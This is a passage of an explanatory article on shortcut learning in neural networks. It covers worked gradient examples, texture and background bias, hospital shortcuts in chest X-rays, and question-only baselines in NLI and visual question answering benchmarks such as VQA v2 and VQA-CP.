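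In a photograph, a feature's availability can depend on how much area it covers. Hermann and colleagues trained a standard image network on pictures of a coloured circle and a coloured square, where each colour gave evidence about the label. The network relied too much on the larger shape's colour, even when that colour was less predictive. Backgrounds usually cover more of a photograph than the animals in front of them. In the waterbird photographs, reducing the background's area or removing its colour made networks more accurate on birds in the "wrong" surroundings.

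### A worked example

The effect of scale is easy to calculate in a model with two weights. This example adapts a case from *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur, 2020). The label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$, equally often. The core feature $x_c$ always equals $y$. The shortcut feature $x_s$ equals $3y$ in 95% of the examples and $-3y$ in the other 5%. A logistic model computes the score $w_c x_c + w_s x_s$ and predicts the label from its sign. Its loss is $\log(1 + e^{-y \cdot \text{score}})$.

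Both weights start at zero, so every example has $p = 0.5$ and pushes equally hard. With learning rate $\eta$, the first step sets the weights to

$$w_c = \frac{\eta}{2} \times 1, \qquad w_s = \frac{\eta}{2} \times (0.95 \times 3 - 0.05 \times 3) = \frac{\eta}{2} \times 2.7.$$

The shortcut's weight is 2.7 times the core's. For an example on which the features disagree, the score multiplied by the correct label is

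$$\frac{\eta}{2}\,(1 - 3 \times 2.7) = -3.55\,\eta.$$

This is negative, so the model misclassifies every such example, even though the core feature always indicates the right answer. The errors come from the size of the shortcut feature. If it had size 1, the weights would be in the ratio 0.9 to 1, and the model would get all the examples right after one step.

Further training repairs the damage. As the model becomes confident about the 95%, their pushes fade, while the misclassified 5% keep pushing hard against the shortcut. At a learning rate of 0.1, the shortcut's weight peaks near 0.8 after about 50 steps and then declines. The 5% come right after a little over 200 steps. Late in training, the two groups' pushes on the shortcut's weight cancel out when

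$$0.95\,e^{-3w_s} = 0.05\,e^{3w_s}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad w_s = \frac{\ln 19}{6} \approx 0.49.$$

The core's weight keeps growing without limit, so the shortcut's share of the score shrinks towards zero. This agrees with a general result in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues, 2017). If some linear rule classifies all the training examples correctly, the ratios between the weights approach those of the max-margin solution. That solution has the smallest possible weights that give every example a margin (its score multiplied by its correct label) of at least 1. Here it is $w_c = 1$ and $w_s = 0$.

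With unlimited training, the model would therefore stop relying on the shortcut, but this would happen very slowly because the weight on the core feature grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. At the same learning rate, it takes more than 50 million steps to reduce the shortcut's contribution to a tenth of the core feature's.

Nagarajan and colleagues showed that neural networks are also affected by how often a shortcut agrees with the label, even when this does not change which rules fit the data. They added a shortcut to a set of images so that each image appeared once with the shortcut agreeing with its label and once with it disagreeing. They then repeated the agreeing copies until they outnumbered the disagreeing ones ten to one. The same rules fitted both versions of the dataset, but networks trained on the unbalanced version relied more on the shortcut.

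### The loss function and the exceptions

Real inputs contain far more than two features, and the extra ones can keep a model relying on a shortcut even with unlimited training. In *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained a linear model on 1,000 examples of 300 numbers each. One of the numbers was a shortcut of size 10 that agreed with the label 90% of the time, another was a core feature of size 1 that always agreed, and the other 298 were random noise. The model got every training example right, but it scored below 40%, worse than guessing, on a test in which the shortcut agreed with the label only 10% of the time.

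The model had used the shortcut for most of the training examples and memorised the exceptions by their noise. With 298 random numbers per example, it could find a combination that happened to fit the roughly 100 exceptions but was useless for new ones. On new examples, the model was right about 90% of the time where the shortcut worked and about 30% where it didn't.

Puli and colleagues attribute shortcut learning to the max-margin solution that the loss function favours. A weight of 0.1 on the shortcut gives the same margin as a weight of 1 on the core feature, so the model can use a smaller weight wherever the shortcut works. It can then use noise features to fit the examples where the shortcut fails. They prove that with a large enough shortcut, few enough exceptions and enough noise features, the max-margin solution depends more on the shortcut than on the core feature. This can happen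 even when the model has fewer weights than training examples.

Nagarajan and colleagues reach a similar conclusion without relying on noise. In their experiments with images, classifying a dataset by its intended features required larger weights as the number of examples grew. A model therefore needs smaller weights to use the shortcut for most examples and the intended features for the few exceptions than to use the intended features for every example.

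These results seem to contradict Hermann and colleagues, who found linear models nearly unbiased. The results probably differ because Hermann and colleagues used artificial inputs that contained only two features, so the models had no noise they could use to memorise exceptions. An experiment by Li and colleagues supports this explanation. A network trained on coloured digits learned the colour quickly and the digit later, but it relied more on colour when the inputs contained random noise. Using smaller batches of examples for each training step reduced this reliance.

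If the loss function is part of the cause, changing it should help. Puli and colleagues tried four losses that encourage equal margins on all examples. A model can't achieve equal margins by treating most examples one way and the exceptions another. Accuracy on the worst group rose from 70.8% to between 75.9% and 80.5% on the waterbird photographs, and from 72.8% to between 79.4% and 82.8% on CelebA. One of the four losses used the same penalty on large scores that Pezeshki and colleagues had proposed, so the improvement from that loss doesn't show which of the two explanations is right.

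The CelebA baseline of 72.8% is also far above the 40.35% that Pezeshki and colleagues reported for ordinary training. Puli and colleagues found that adjusting the learning rate and weight decay (a penalty on large weights) could change the worst-group score by more than 20 points. A network's reliance on a shortcut therefore depends a good deal on ordinary training settings, as well as on the data and the loss.

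### When one input is easier to learn from

The same reasoning applies to a network with two inputs, such as a picture and a question. Wu, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing and Overcoming the Greedy Nature of Learning*, propose that joint training is greedy: the network comes to rely on whichever input it learns from fastest and doesn't learn to use the other properly. They tested this on networks with two branches, one per input, that exchange information. To measure how much the first branch gains from the second input, they computed

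$$u = \frac{A_{\text{both}} - A_{\text{own}}}{A_{\text{both}}},$$

where $A_{\text{both}}$ is the branch's accuracy with information from both inputs and $A_{\text{own}}$ is its accuracy with its own input alone. In a network that recognised hand gestures from colour video and depth measurements, the value was 0.63 for depth and 0.01 for colour. The colour branch needed the depth data badly, while the depth branch gained almost nothing from colour.

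Greedy learning did the most harm in an experiment that paired a grey image of a digit with a coloured one. The colour was correlated with the digit in training but hardly at all in the test. A network that received only grey images scored 99.14%, while one trained on both kinds scored 45.26%. Wu and colleagues then monitored how fast the network was learning from each input and gave extra training to the slower one, which raised the score to 91.01%. Greedy learning did little harm on more ordinary tasks. The gesture network with two inputs scored 79.81%, compared with 77.59% for the best network with one input, and the extra training raised its score only to 80.22%.

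The branches in most of these experiments started with random weights. A large vision-language model usually starts with a much greater imbalance, because its language model has already been trained on text, some of which describes how things look. In *Learning to See Before Seeing*, Han, Tong and colleagues (2025) investigated what this text training contributes to visual ability. They trained language models on controlled mixtures of text, connected each to an image encoder, gave them all the same training on images, and compared their scores on 16 visual benchmarks.

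Text that describes the visual world helped, but a small amount was enough. Code, mathematics and scientific reasoning helped more, and performance kept improving until they made up about 75% of the text. The best mixture for visual tasks had about 60% reasoning text and 15% visual description. More reasoning text improved performance on reasoning-heavy visual questions with all three image encoders tested. Perception depended more on the encoder and on the later training with images.

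Knowledge from text can help a model make sense of an image, so it isn't a shortcut in itself, but it also makes the question's wording a highly available source of answers. If the language model already gives the correct word a probability of 0.95 from the question alone, the loss is small, and so is the gradient that would train the model to use the image. This reasoning extends gradient starvation to a case that the experiments on small networks didn't test. Han and colleagues acknowledge the risk and describe "blind" training on visual instructions as a way to reveal how models can "hack" visual tasks with language.

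### What scale and more data change

A larger network has more capacity to learn the intended rule, but also to memorise exceptions. In *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) found that the second effect can outweigh the first. They trained networks of increasing width on CelebA, giving extra weight to examples from rare groups. The narrowest network had an error rate of 25.6% on its worst group. Networks wide enough to fit all the training examples had worst-group error rates above 60%, although their average error was lower. Without the extra weight, worst-group error was high at every width.

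The same researchers found conditions in which size helps. In simulations where the shortcut was wrong as often as it was right, the largest models did best on the worst group. Larger models also did best when the researchers replaced the spurious features with noise. Greater size hurt only when the shortcut worked for a large majority of examples and was informative enough compared with the core features.

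More data of the same kind may not help, because the shortcut still works for the same share of examples. The content of the extra examples matters more than their number. Sagawa and colleagues discarded majority examples until the groups were balanced, which left less than 5% of the data. A large model trained on this subset did about as well as a small model trained on the full dataset, both on average and on the worst-performing group.

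Evidence from vision-language models is more encouraging about scale but harder to interpret. Han and colleagues compared language models with between 340 million and 13 billion weights, trained on up to 100 billion tokens of web text. Average scores on visual benchmarks rose with both model size and the amount of text. Performance at reading text and charts in images depended much more on model size than on the amount of text. On tasks such as counting and spatial understanding, the smaller models stopped improving early. A larger language model can raise these scores either by interpreting images better or by guessing better without them.

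## Shortcuts inside the image: texture, background and hospital marks

A model that uses the picture can still take a shortcut by relying on the wrong part of it. Researchers look for such shortcuts by changing one part of a picture, or by using pictures from a different source, and checking whether the model still answers correctly.

### Cat shapes with elephant skin

The best-known test sets an object's shape against its texture. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2018), Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues first removed texture by turning photographs into silhouettes and line drawings. Standard classifiers did much worse than people on these, but they had never trained on drawings, so the unfamiliar style could have caused the errors. The researchers then made more photo-like pictures in which shape and texture indicated different categories. In this cue-conflict test,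 the model's answer shows which of the two features (cues) it follows.

They began with 160 photographs of objects, ten for each of 16 categories, and 48 pictures of textures, such as elephant skin or rows of bottles. All four classifiers in the study recognised every one of these source pictures. A style-transfer program then merged them in pairs. To put elephant skin on a cat, the program repeatedly adjusts a picture until an image network's responses meet two conditions. The responses at each position should resemble those to the cat, which preserves the outlines, and the picture's Gram matrix should resemble that of the elephant skin. The entries of this matrix are

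$$G_{ij} = \sum_k F_{ik} F_{jk},$$

where $F_{ik}$ is the strength of feature $i$ at position $k$. Because the sum runs over all positions, the matrix records which features occur together but not where, so it describes texture without layout.

The researchers showed 1,280 merged pictures to people and classifiers, and computed

$$\text{shape bias} = \frac{n_{\text{shape}}}{n_{\text{shape}} + n_{\text{texture}}},$$

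where $n_{\text{shape}}$ counts the answers that match the shape's category and $n_{\text{texture}}$ those that match the texture's. Answers that match neither don't count. People, who saw each picture for 0.3 seconds, had a shape bias of 95.9%. AlexNet scored 42.9%, GoogLeNet 31.2%, ResNet-50 22.1% and VGG-16 17.2%.

The training data explain much of this preference. The classifiers had trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, and small patches are enough to classify much of it. A network limited to patches nine pixels wide had the right category among its top five guesses for 70.0% of ImageNet's test photographs. Geirhos and colleagues repainted all of ImageNet in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer indicated the category. After training on these pictures, the small-patch network reached 10.0% on new repainted photographs, while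 an ordinary ResNet-50 reached 79.0%. That ResNet-50 had a shape bias of 81%, so the same design can learn shapes when textures don't help.

The exact percentages are less reliable than the general finding. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 88 people to name the shapes or textures in cue-conflict pictures for *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, their agreement was 0.73 for shapes but only 0.29 for textures. People may therefore have chosen shapes partly because they couldn't make out the textures. In other pictures, the texture hides the shape, as when elephant skin covers a keyboard.

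Kim and colleagues also object to the formula, because a model that recognises 8% of shapes and 2% of textures gets the same shape bias as one that recognises 80% and 20%. The score also depends on which answer categories are allowed. When ImageNet classifiers could answer with any of their categories, they named the shape in 4% of cases and the texture in 21%, on average. With a restricted list, the figures were 20% and 30%. Those averages correspond to shape biases of 16% with the full list and 40% with the restricted one, for the same networks and pictures. Kim and colleagues propose scoring recognition of shape and of texture separately instead, over the full list of categories.

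### Changing the background

Background tests either edit the area around an object or use photographs with unusual surroundings. *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* (2022) takes the first approach, adding random noise only to regions outside the object. On photographs of loggerhead turtles, background noise cut ResNet-50's accuracy from 96.9% to 23.1% and EfficientNet-B7's from 89.2% to 53.8%. These results cover only one category, and noise is an unnatural change that may also disrupt how a network processes the turtle.

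*Spuriosity Rankings* (2022) sorts the existing photographs in each category by how strongly they show its usual spurious features, instead of editing them. The paper compares the accuracy of 89 models at the top and bottom of each ranking. Different models tended to have large gaps on the same categories, with an average correlation of 0.69 between pairs of models. One can therefore predict fairly well from a picture's category, without knowing the model, whether a missing background will cause errors.

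### Chest X-rays that reveal the hospital

With medical images, researchers can change the source of the data without editing any pictures. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained networks on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a network scores a random X-ray with pneumonia higher than a random one without it (0.5 for random guessing).

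A network trained on X-rays from two hospitals, Mount Sinai and NIH, scored 0.931 on new X-rays from both, but 0.815 on X-rays from a third hospital system, in Indiana. It also scored lower when tested on each of its own hospitals separately, with 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at NIH. The combined test was easier because 34.2% of Mount Sinai's X-rays showed pneumonia, compared with 1.2% of NIH's. In the pooled data, Mount Sinai supplied 91% of the X-rays with pneumonia and NIH supplied 80% of those without. A rule that ignored the lungs and rated every Mount Sinai X-ray as more likely to show pneumonia than any NIH X-ray scored 0.861.

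Another network identified the hospital correctly for 99.95% of NIH's X-rays and 99.98% of Mount Sinai's. This shows that the shortcut was available, but not that the pneumonia network used it. To test that, Zech and colleagues assembled groups of 20,000 patients that differed only in how common pneumonia was at each hospital. With equal rates, the network scored 0.739 on X-rays from the two hospitals and 0.732 on Indiana's. When the rates were 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, it scored 0.899 on X-rays from the two hospitals and 0.641 on Indiana's. The Indiana data included only 39 cases of pneumonia, so the size of the drop there is uncertain, but the large gain at the two hospitals clearly didn't carry over.

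Limiting a system to one hospital may not solve the problem. Within Mount Sinai, a network could tell inpatient X-rays from emergency-department ones without error, and pneumonia was more common among the inpatients. The two departments used machines from different manufacturers.

Early COVID-19 classifiers had a more extreme version of this problem. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) built their training data the way several teams had. The X-rays with COVID-19 came from a collection of published figures and web images, and those without it came from NIH, so any difference between the two sources predicted the disease perfectly. Janizek explains in an article from the University of Washington's computer science school (Allen School, 2021) that methods for reducing weaker associations don't work on a perfect one.

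The networks lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain. Simpler networks had the same problem, as did networks that DeGrave and colleagues trained on the Valencia data, where X-rays with and without COVID-19 came from the same region. To check whether the gap arose because the two collections defined COVID-19 differently, the researchers counted only cases in which a radiologist had seen signs of the disease, and the gap remained.

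A test at another hospital can also miss shortcuts that work in both places. Networks could recognise a patient's sex from X-rays in either collection, so if COVID-19 were more common among men in both, a network could use sex to predict the disease and still pass. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that only a minority of their networks' performance came from signs of disease. A review one year into the pandemic found a lack of clinically viable models, and *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* names shortcut learning as a major reason for this.

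### Heat maps as evidence

A drop in performance at a new hospital doesn't reveal which feature caused it. Heat maps, also called saliency maps, can suggest candidates by colouring each part of a picture according to its effect on the model's output. DeGrave and colleagues computed the effect of pixel $i$ in X-ray $x$ as

$$\phi_i(x) = \mathbb{E}_{x',\,\alpha}\left[(x_i - x'_i)\,\frac{\partial f(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\right],$$

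where $f$ is the network's output, $x'$ is a random comparison X-ray and $\alpha$ is a random number between 0 and 1. The formula blends the comparison X-ray into the real one and averages the pixel's influence along the way.

Some of their maps highlighted the lungs. Others highlighted the corners of the picture, the diaphragm, or the markers that label the left or right side of the body. The researchers then tested the markers by swapping them between an X-ray with COVID-19 and one without. The swap multiplied the network's odds of COVID-19 for the X-ray without it by about a million. Of 1,000 swaps of random patches of the same size, only four raised the odds more. This experiment is much stronger evidence than the map that prompted it, though the reported figures are for a single pair of X-rays.

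Without such an experiment, a heat map can be misleading. Zech and colleagues adjusted their heat maps to show only the strongest regions, and these maps highlighted a metal token that technicians place near the corner of the X-ray. When they examined all 49 regions of each map, an average of 35.7 were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% confidence, so covering the token would probably not hide the hospital.

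Heat maps also show where a useful feature is, but not what it is. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks that each detect one possible shortcut, such as a difference in sharpness or contrast between X-rays with and without COVID-19. The networks detected both differences in COVIDx, an early public dataset, but neither in three datasets that medical professionals had curated. A classifier that relied on sharpness could produce a map centred on the lungs, since the lungs are as sharp or blurred as the rest of the picture. Looking at only a few maps makes a shortcut even easier to miss. Janizek warns that a system may seem to behave well on a handful of X-rays, with problems becoming clear only over many.

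### Removing one shortcut can strengthen another

Most of the experiments so far deal with one shortcut at a time, but real pictures contain several. Li, Evtimov and colleagues, in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, built a dataset called UrbanCars to study two together. Each picture shows a car against a background, with another object beside it, such as a fire hydrant or a cow. The task is to classify the car as an urban type, such as a sedan, or a country type, such as a truck. In the training pictures, the background and the object each match the car's type 95% of the time, independently of each other, so both are misleading in only 0.25% of the pictures.

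A standard network correctly classified 97.6% of pictures with the same mix. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, when the background, the object or both didn't match the car. The other rows are for group DRO, a training method that gives more weight to the groups of pictures on which the network does worst. It needs labels for the misleading features in each picture.

| Training | Background misleading | Object misleading | Both misleading |
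|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | −15.3 | −11.2 | −69.2 |
| Group DRO with background labels | −4.2 | −26.9 | −56.5 |
| Group DRO with object labels | −31.4 | −0.5 | −54.9 |
| Group DRO with both sets of labels | −10.9 | −3.6 | −16.4 |

In the first row, the loss when both features are misleading is far greater than the other two losses combined. A majority vote among the car, the background and the object would produce a similar pattern, because it takes two wrong votes to produce a wrong answer. A test that changes only the background would therefore make this network look much safer than it is.

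Correcting for one shortcut more than doubled the damage from the other, probably because once the background stops helping, the object still predicts the type of car 95% of the time and is easier to learn than the car's shape. Using both sets of labels avoided this, but few real datasets have labels for every shortcut.

Li and colleagues also found a shortcut in ImageNet. Many of its training photographs of cardboard cartons carry a watermark in Chinese characters, and heat maps suggested that ResNet-50 was using it to recognize cartons. When the researchers put a similar watermark on all the test photographs, the network's overall accuracy fell from 76.1% to 49.4%, while its accuracy on cartons rose by 40 percentage points.

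The evidence that removing one shortcut strengthens another is weaker here than in UrbanCars. Training on repainted pictures to reduce reliance on texture increased the watermark's benefit on cartons from 30 to 36 points. ImageNet has only 50 test photographs of cartons, so the difference is three photographs.

### Shape bias in vision-language models

The watermark also affected CLIP, which learned from captions instead of ImageNet's labels. It raised CLIP's accuracy on cartons by 12 to 16 points, while overall accuracy fell by less than 5 points. Many large vision-language models use CLIP's image encoder, so its weaknesses could carry over to them.

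Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues (2024), in *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?*, gave vision-language models the original cue-conflict pictures and asked them to choose among the 16 categories. The models' shape bias ranged from 52.9% to 73.8%. Most were above the CLIP encoder's level of about 60%, and all were well above ResNet-50's 22%, but none came close to the human level. Learning from language may partly explain the higher shape bias, since *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) reports that adding language guidance to the training of ordinary image classifiers also moves them towards shape.

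The wording of the question could change a model's preference for shape or texture. Gavrikov and colleagues searched automatically for effective prompts and moved one model's shape bias between 49% and 72%, with little effect on how often it named one of the two categories. People can't switch completely either. In the original experiments, participants told to ignore shape still had a shape bias of about 70%.

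Answering by texture is reasonable when a question asks what best describes the picture, but it is an error when the question says to use a different feature. Gavrikov, Uselis and colleagues (2026), in *Steering What VLMs Should See Beyond the Limits of Prompting*, tested this on recent open-weight models, including versions of Qwen3.5, InternVL3.5 and Gemma 4. They used seven new types of conflict, such as two photographs side by side, one photograph partly covering another, or an object with a different object's name written over it.

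With a neutral question, the smallest Qwen3.5 model chose the object over the written word 29.4% of the time, and the largest 96.5%. People chose the object 67.5% of the time. *From What to How* (2025) found that text in images was a particular weakness of CLIP, but the largest of these newer models mostly ignored such text unless the question asked for it.

When the question named the feature, the four models studied most closely could report the left, right, top or bottom photograph almost perfectly, and the written word at least 98% of the time. They were much worse at identifying the photograph in front or the one behind. Even with optimised prompts, Qwen3.5-9B scored only 68.4% for the front photograph and 63.2% for the one behind. Simple classifiers were also worse at recovering these two photographs from the model's internal vectors, which suggests that the language model doesn't receive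 the information in an easily usable form. Adding specially trained vectors to the image encoder raised both scores above 97%, so the picture did contain the information and the encoder could extract it.

These results show that 2026 models still have some difficulties selecting visual features. The seven conflicts didn't include texture versus shape, so the results don't update the figures for that conflict.

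### Unusual backgrounds and misleading objects

CLIP also depends partly on backgrounds, even without training on a dataset that pairs birds with particular surroundings. *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022) reports that CLIP recognised 88.3% of waterbirds on water but 70.1% of those on land.

Those pictures artificially combine birds and backgrounds. The CounterAnimal dataset instead uses natural photographs, divided into animals in common surroundings and animals in unusual ones. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) found gaps of more than 5 points between the two groups for all the CLIP models it examined. But for two of those models, a method that isolates the animal from its background barely changed gaps of about 10 and 6 points. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) attributes the lower scores mainly to unusual viewpoints, differences in size and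 confusion between similar animals. CounterAnimal scores therefore can't be taken to measure background reliance alone.

SpuriVerse extends the search to questions about whole scenes. In one example, a person holds an umbrella in bright sunshine, and a model answers that the weather is rainy. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (Yang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) started with 11,225 questions that GPT-4o had answered wrongly. GPT-4o and then human reviewers narrowed these down to 194 errors that seemed to come from a misleading feature. For each error, the researchers generated ten pictures with the feature and ten without it. They kept the 124 questions for which the feature lowered the accuracy of at least one of three models by 30 points or more.

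All 15 models tested scored between 15.3% and 37.9% on the original 124 questions, below the 40.7% expected from random guessing. The questions came from GPT-4o's errors, and other models may share its weaknesses, so these scores aren't a fair estimate of how often models make such mistakes. The generated pictures are better evidence, especially for models that weren't used in the selection. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 37.4% on pictures with the misleading feature and 78.8% on ordinary questions from the same benchmarks. The ordinary questions may be easier in other ways, so the feature may not account for the whole gap. Newer models have replaced those in the study, and its scores don't show how often the same features mislead models of 2026.

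A blind test, which withholds the picture, would miss this kind of failure. It removes the umbrella and the sunshine together, so it can't show which of them the model uses when it has the picture. The pneumonia network, for example, could only have guessed without an X-ray, with an AUC of 0.5. Its score of 0.931 would therefore look like proof that it could read X-rays, although recognising the hospital would have been enough for 0.861.

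Warning models about misleading features helped somewhat, raising GPT-4o's score on the original questions from 16.1% to 41.9%. Fine-tuning helped more. After training on generated pictures for some of the misleading features, Qwen2.5-VL-7B improved from 35.2% to 78.4% on questions about features it hadn't trained on. Yang and colleagues interpret this as learning to pay attention to the whole scene. However, the misleading feature suggested the wrong answer in every training picture, so the model could have learned simply to reject the most tempting answer. That would be another shortcut, and it would fit the 14% drop in performance on ordinary questions, where the tempting answer is often right.

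## Answering from part of the input: the test and what it proves

A model that calls a sunny scene rainy because of an umbrella is at least using the picture, but models can answer many test questions correctly without any picture. Researchers look for this more basic weakness with a partial-input test, which withholds part of the input from the model. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber, 2019) describes the usual procedure.

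1. Choose which part of the input to keep, such as the question without its image.
2. Cut every training and test example down to that part.
3. Train a new model from scratch on the reduced training examples.
4. Measure its accuracy on the reduced test examples.

The natural comparison is with the majority baseline, the score for always giving the most common answer. If the new model scores well above it, the part of the input that the researchers kept contains clues to the right answer.

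### Judging two sentences from one

The test became well known through natural language inference, in which a model judges how one sentence (the hypothesis) relates to another (the premise). Nobody should be able to do this without the premise. In *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) trained a network on only the hypotheses from ten datasets. It beat the majority baseline on six of them and only matched it on the other four. On SNLI it scored 69.0%, compared with a baseline of 34.3%. On another of the six, it scored 86.6%, compared with 80.6% for the best published model that received both sentences.

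Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) showed in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* that even a very simple program could do this. The program recorded only which words and pairs of neighbouring words a sentence contained. Given only the hypothesis, it correctly labelled 67.0% of SNLI and 52% to 54% of MultiNLI, a later dataset with more varied text.

The clues came from the way people wrote the hypotheses. For SNLI, workers read the caption of a photograph and wrote one sentence that was definitely true, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. One caption described a woman selling bamboo sticks and talking to two men on a loading dock. The true sentence was "There are at least three people on a loading dock", the uncertain one said that she sells the sticks "to help provide for her family", and the false one said that she is "not taking money"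 for them. Workers often made true sentences by generalising, uncertain ones by adding a purpose, and false ones by adding a negation. The example in their instructions may have encouraged this, since in it dogs in a field became "animals outdoors" and some puppies were running "to catch a stick".

These habits left words that predict the label. Poliak and colleagues found "Nobody" in 52 hypotheses, all of them contradictions. "Cat" also signaled contradiction, which Gururangan and colleagues attribute to the many dogs in the original photographs. Replacing the workers with language models doesn't remove the problem. In *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text* (2025), classifiers that received only the hypothesis reached 86% to 96% accuracy on versions of SNLI with hypotheses written by three language models.

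Some clues rely on knowledge about the world. One of the ten datasets asks whether a participant in an event was sentient. The network correctly accepted "Experts were sentient" and rejected "The campaign was sentient", as a person could without reading the premise. In another dataset, the clue was bad grammar. An automatic procedure had swapped words to create the hypotheses, and the swaps that changed the meaning often produced nonsense. In a sample of 50 hypotheses that the network correctly labelled as not following, only 20% were grammatical. Both kinds of clue can raise a partial-input score, although only the second is clearly a defect of the dataset.

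Gururangan and colleagues then tested whether models that received both sentences used the giveaways too. They divided SNLI's test examples into easy ones, which their simple program had labelled correctly from the hypothesis, and hard ones, which it hadn't. The best of three full models scored 93.4% on the easy examples and 72.7% on the hard ones. They conclude that such models "rely heavily" on the giveaways. The gap is consistent with this conclusion but doesn't prove it, because examples without obvious clues may also require subtler reasoning. The simple program scores 0% on the hard examples by definition, so a model that got nearly three quarters of them right must also have used something else.

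### Answering a question without its picture

Question-only models were doing well on visual question answering before the work on sentence pairs. In *Ask Your Neurons* (2016), a network given the images scored 19.43% on DAQUAR, an early set of questions about photographs, and one given only the questions scored 17.15%. The best question-only network scored more than nine points higher than people who answered without seeing the pictures. It had trained on DAQUAR's answers and could learn which ones were common, while the people had only common sense.

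The much larger VQA dataset had the same weakness, even though its creators had told workers to write questions that required the image. Goyal, Khot and colleagues (2016) found in *Making the V in VQA Matter* that a question-only network scored 48.21%, compared with 60.36% for the best model that used the images. The answer was "tennis" for 41% of the questions beginning "What sport is" and "2" for 39% of those beginning "How many". For questions beginning "Do you see a", answering "yes" without reading further scored 87%. The workers could see the picture as they wrote their questions, and people rarely ask whether a picture contains a clock tower unless it does.

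*Analyzing the Behavior of Visual Question Answering Models* (2016) gives more direct evidence about models that did receive images. These models often settled on an answer after only half the question and often kept the same answer when the image changed.

### Balanced pairs

To solve this problem, the answers have to vary for each question separately. Making every answer equally common overall isn't enough, because "yes" and "no" could each be right half the time while "yes" remained the answer to 98% of the questions beginning "Is there a clock". *Yin and Yang* (2015) did this for yes-or-no questions about clip-art scenes, which are easy to alter. Goyal and colleagues later did it for ordinary photographs by finding a second picture for each question.

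Goyal and colleagues showed workers a question, its answer, and the 24 images that an image network rated most similar to the original. The workers picked one for which the question still made sense but had a different answer. Ten other people then answered the question for the new image. This produced balanced pairs, in which the same question has different right answers for two similar images. A question-only model gives the same answer both times, so it must be wrong about at least one of the two images. The enlarged dataset, released as VQA v2, has about 1.1 million combinations of image and question.

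The balancing was incomplete. For 22% of the original questions, workers found no suitable picture among the 24, sometimes because the answer hardly ever varies, as with the colour of a banana. In about 9% of cases, the most common answer for the new picture was the same as for the old one. A question-only network trained on VQA v2 still scored 43.01%, compared with 24.04% for always answering "yes".

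Models trained on the original dataset did worse on the balanced one. The question-only network lost 6.8 points, and three models that used images lost between 6.1 and 6.8. The best model's lead over the question-only network therefore stayed at 12 to 13 points. This suggests that the models that used images had been getting about as much help from the question's wording as the question-only network had, and that the image added a fairly constant amount. Training on the balanced data recovered most of the loss, partly because it had twice as many examples.

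Pairs also allow a stricter score, which gives credit only when a model is right about both images. HieCoAtt, a model with 50.31% accuracy on the individual questions, was right about both images in 13.5% of pairs and gave the same answer to both in 59.9%. After training on balanced data, the figures were 17.7% and 49.4%. A model that can't tell the two images apart can still get a decent score on individual questions, because the answer it gives to both is often right for one of them.

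### Changing the frequencies of the answers

VQA v2 weakened the language priors, but those that remained were the same in its training and test questions, so a model could still score better by learning them. In *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer*, Agrawal, Batra and colleagues (2017) built a test with different priors from the training set. They grouped the existing questions by their opening words and answer, so all the "What color is the" questions with the answer "white" formed one group. They then put each whole group into either the training set or the test set. In one version of the resulting dataset, VQA-CP (for "changing priors"), the most common answer to "What sport" questions was "tennis" in training and "skiing" in the test.

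Scores fell steeply on the rearranged version. SAN, a widely used model, scored 52.02% when trained and tested on VQA v2 and 24.96% on the rearranged version. MCB, which had won a 2016 competition on the original dataset, fell from 59.71% to 36.33%, and a question-only network fell from 43.01% to 15.95%. The images came from the same collection, so unfamiliar kinds of picture can't explain the drop. But the rearrangement is extreme. If, for questions that begin a certain way, every "yes" example is in the training set and every "no" example is in the test set, then answering "yes" is a reasonable pattern to learn from the training data, even for a model that also uses the image.

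Researchers soon published many methods for improving scores on VQA-CP. Teney, Kafle and colleagues (2020) showed in *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing* that much of the improvement could come from exploiting how the dataset was built. Answers that are common in training for a given question opening are rare in the test, and vice versa, so a method can score higher simply by avoiding common answers. They demonstrated this with two deliberately useless methods. One takes an ordinary trained network and gives its second-ranked answer. The other uses only the opening of the question. It counts how often each answer followed that opening in training, then picks an answer at random, favouring the rare ones. The table shows the accuracy of both methods on yes-or-no questions.

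| Method | Held-out questions with training frequencies | VQA-CP test |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary trained network | 79.45% | 42.98% |
| The same network, preferred answer discarded | 44.12% | 82.44% |
| Random answers, rare ones favoured | 55.36% | 83.25% |

The best published method in Teney and colleagues' comparison scored 72.78% on the same test questions, so random answering beat it.

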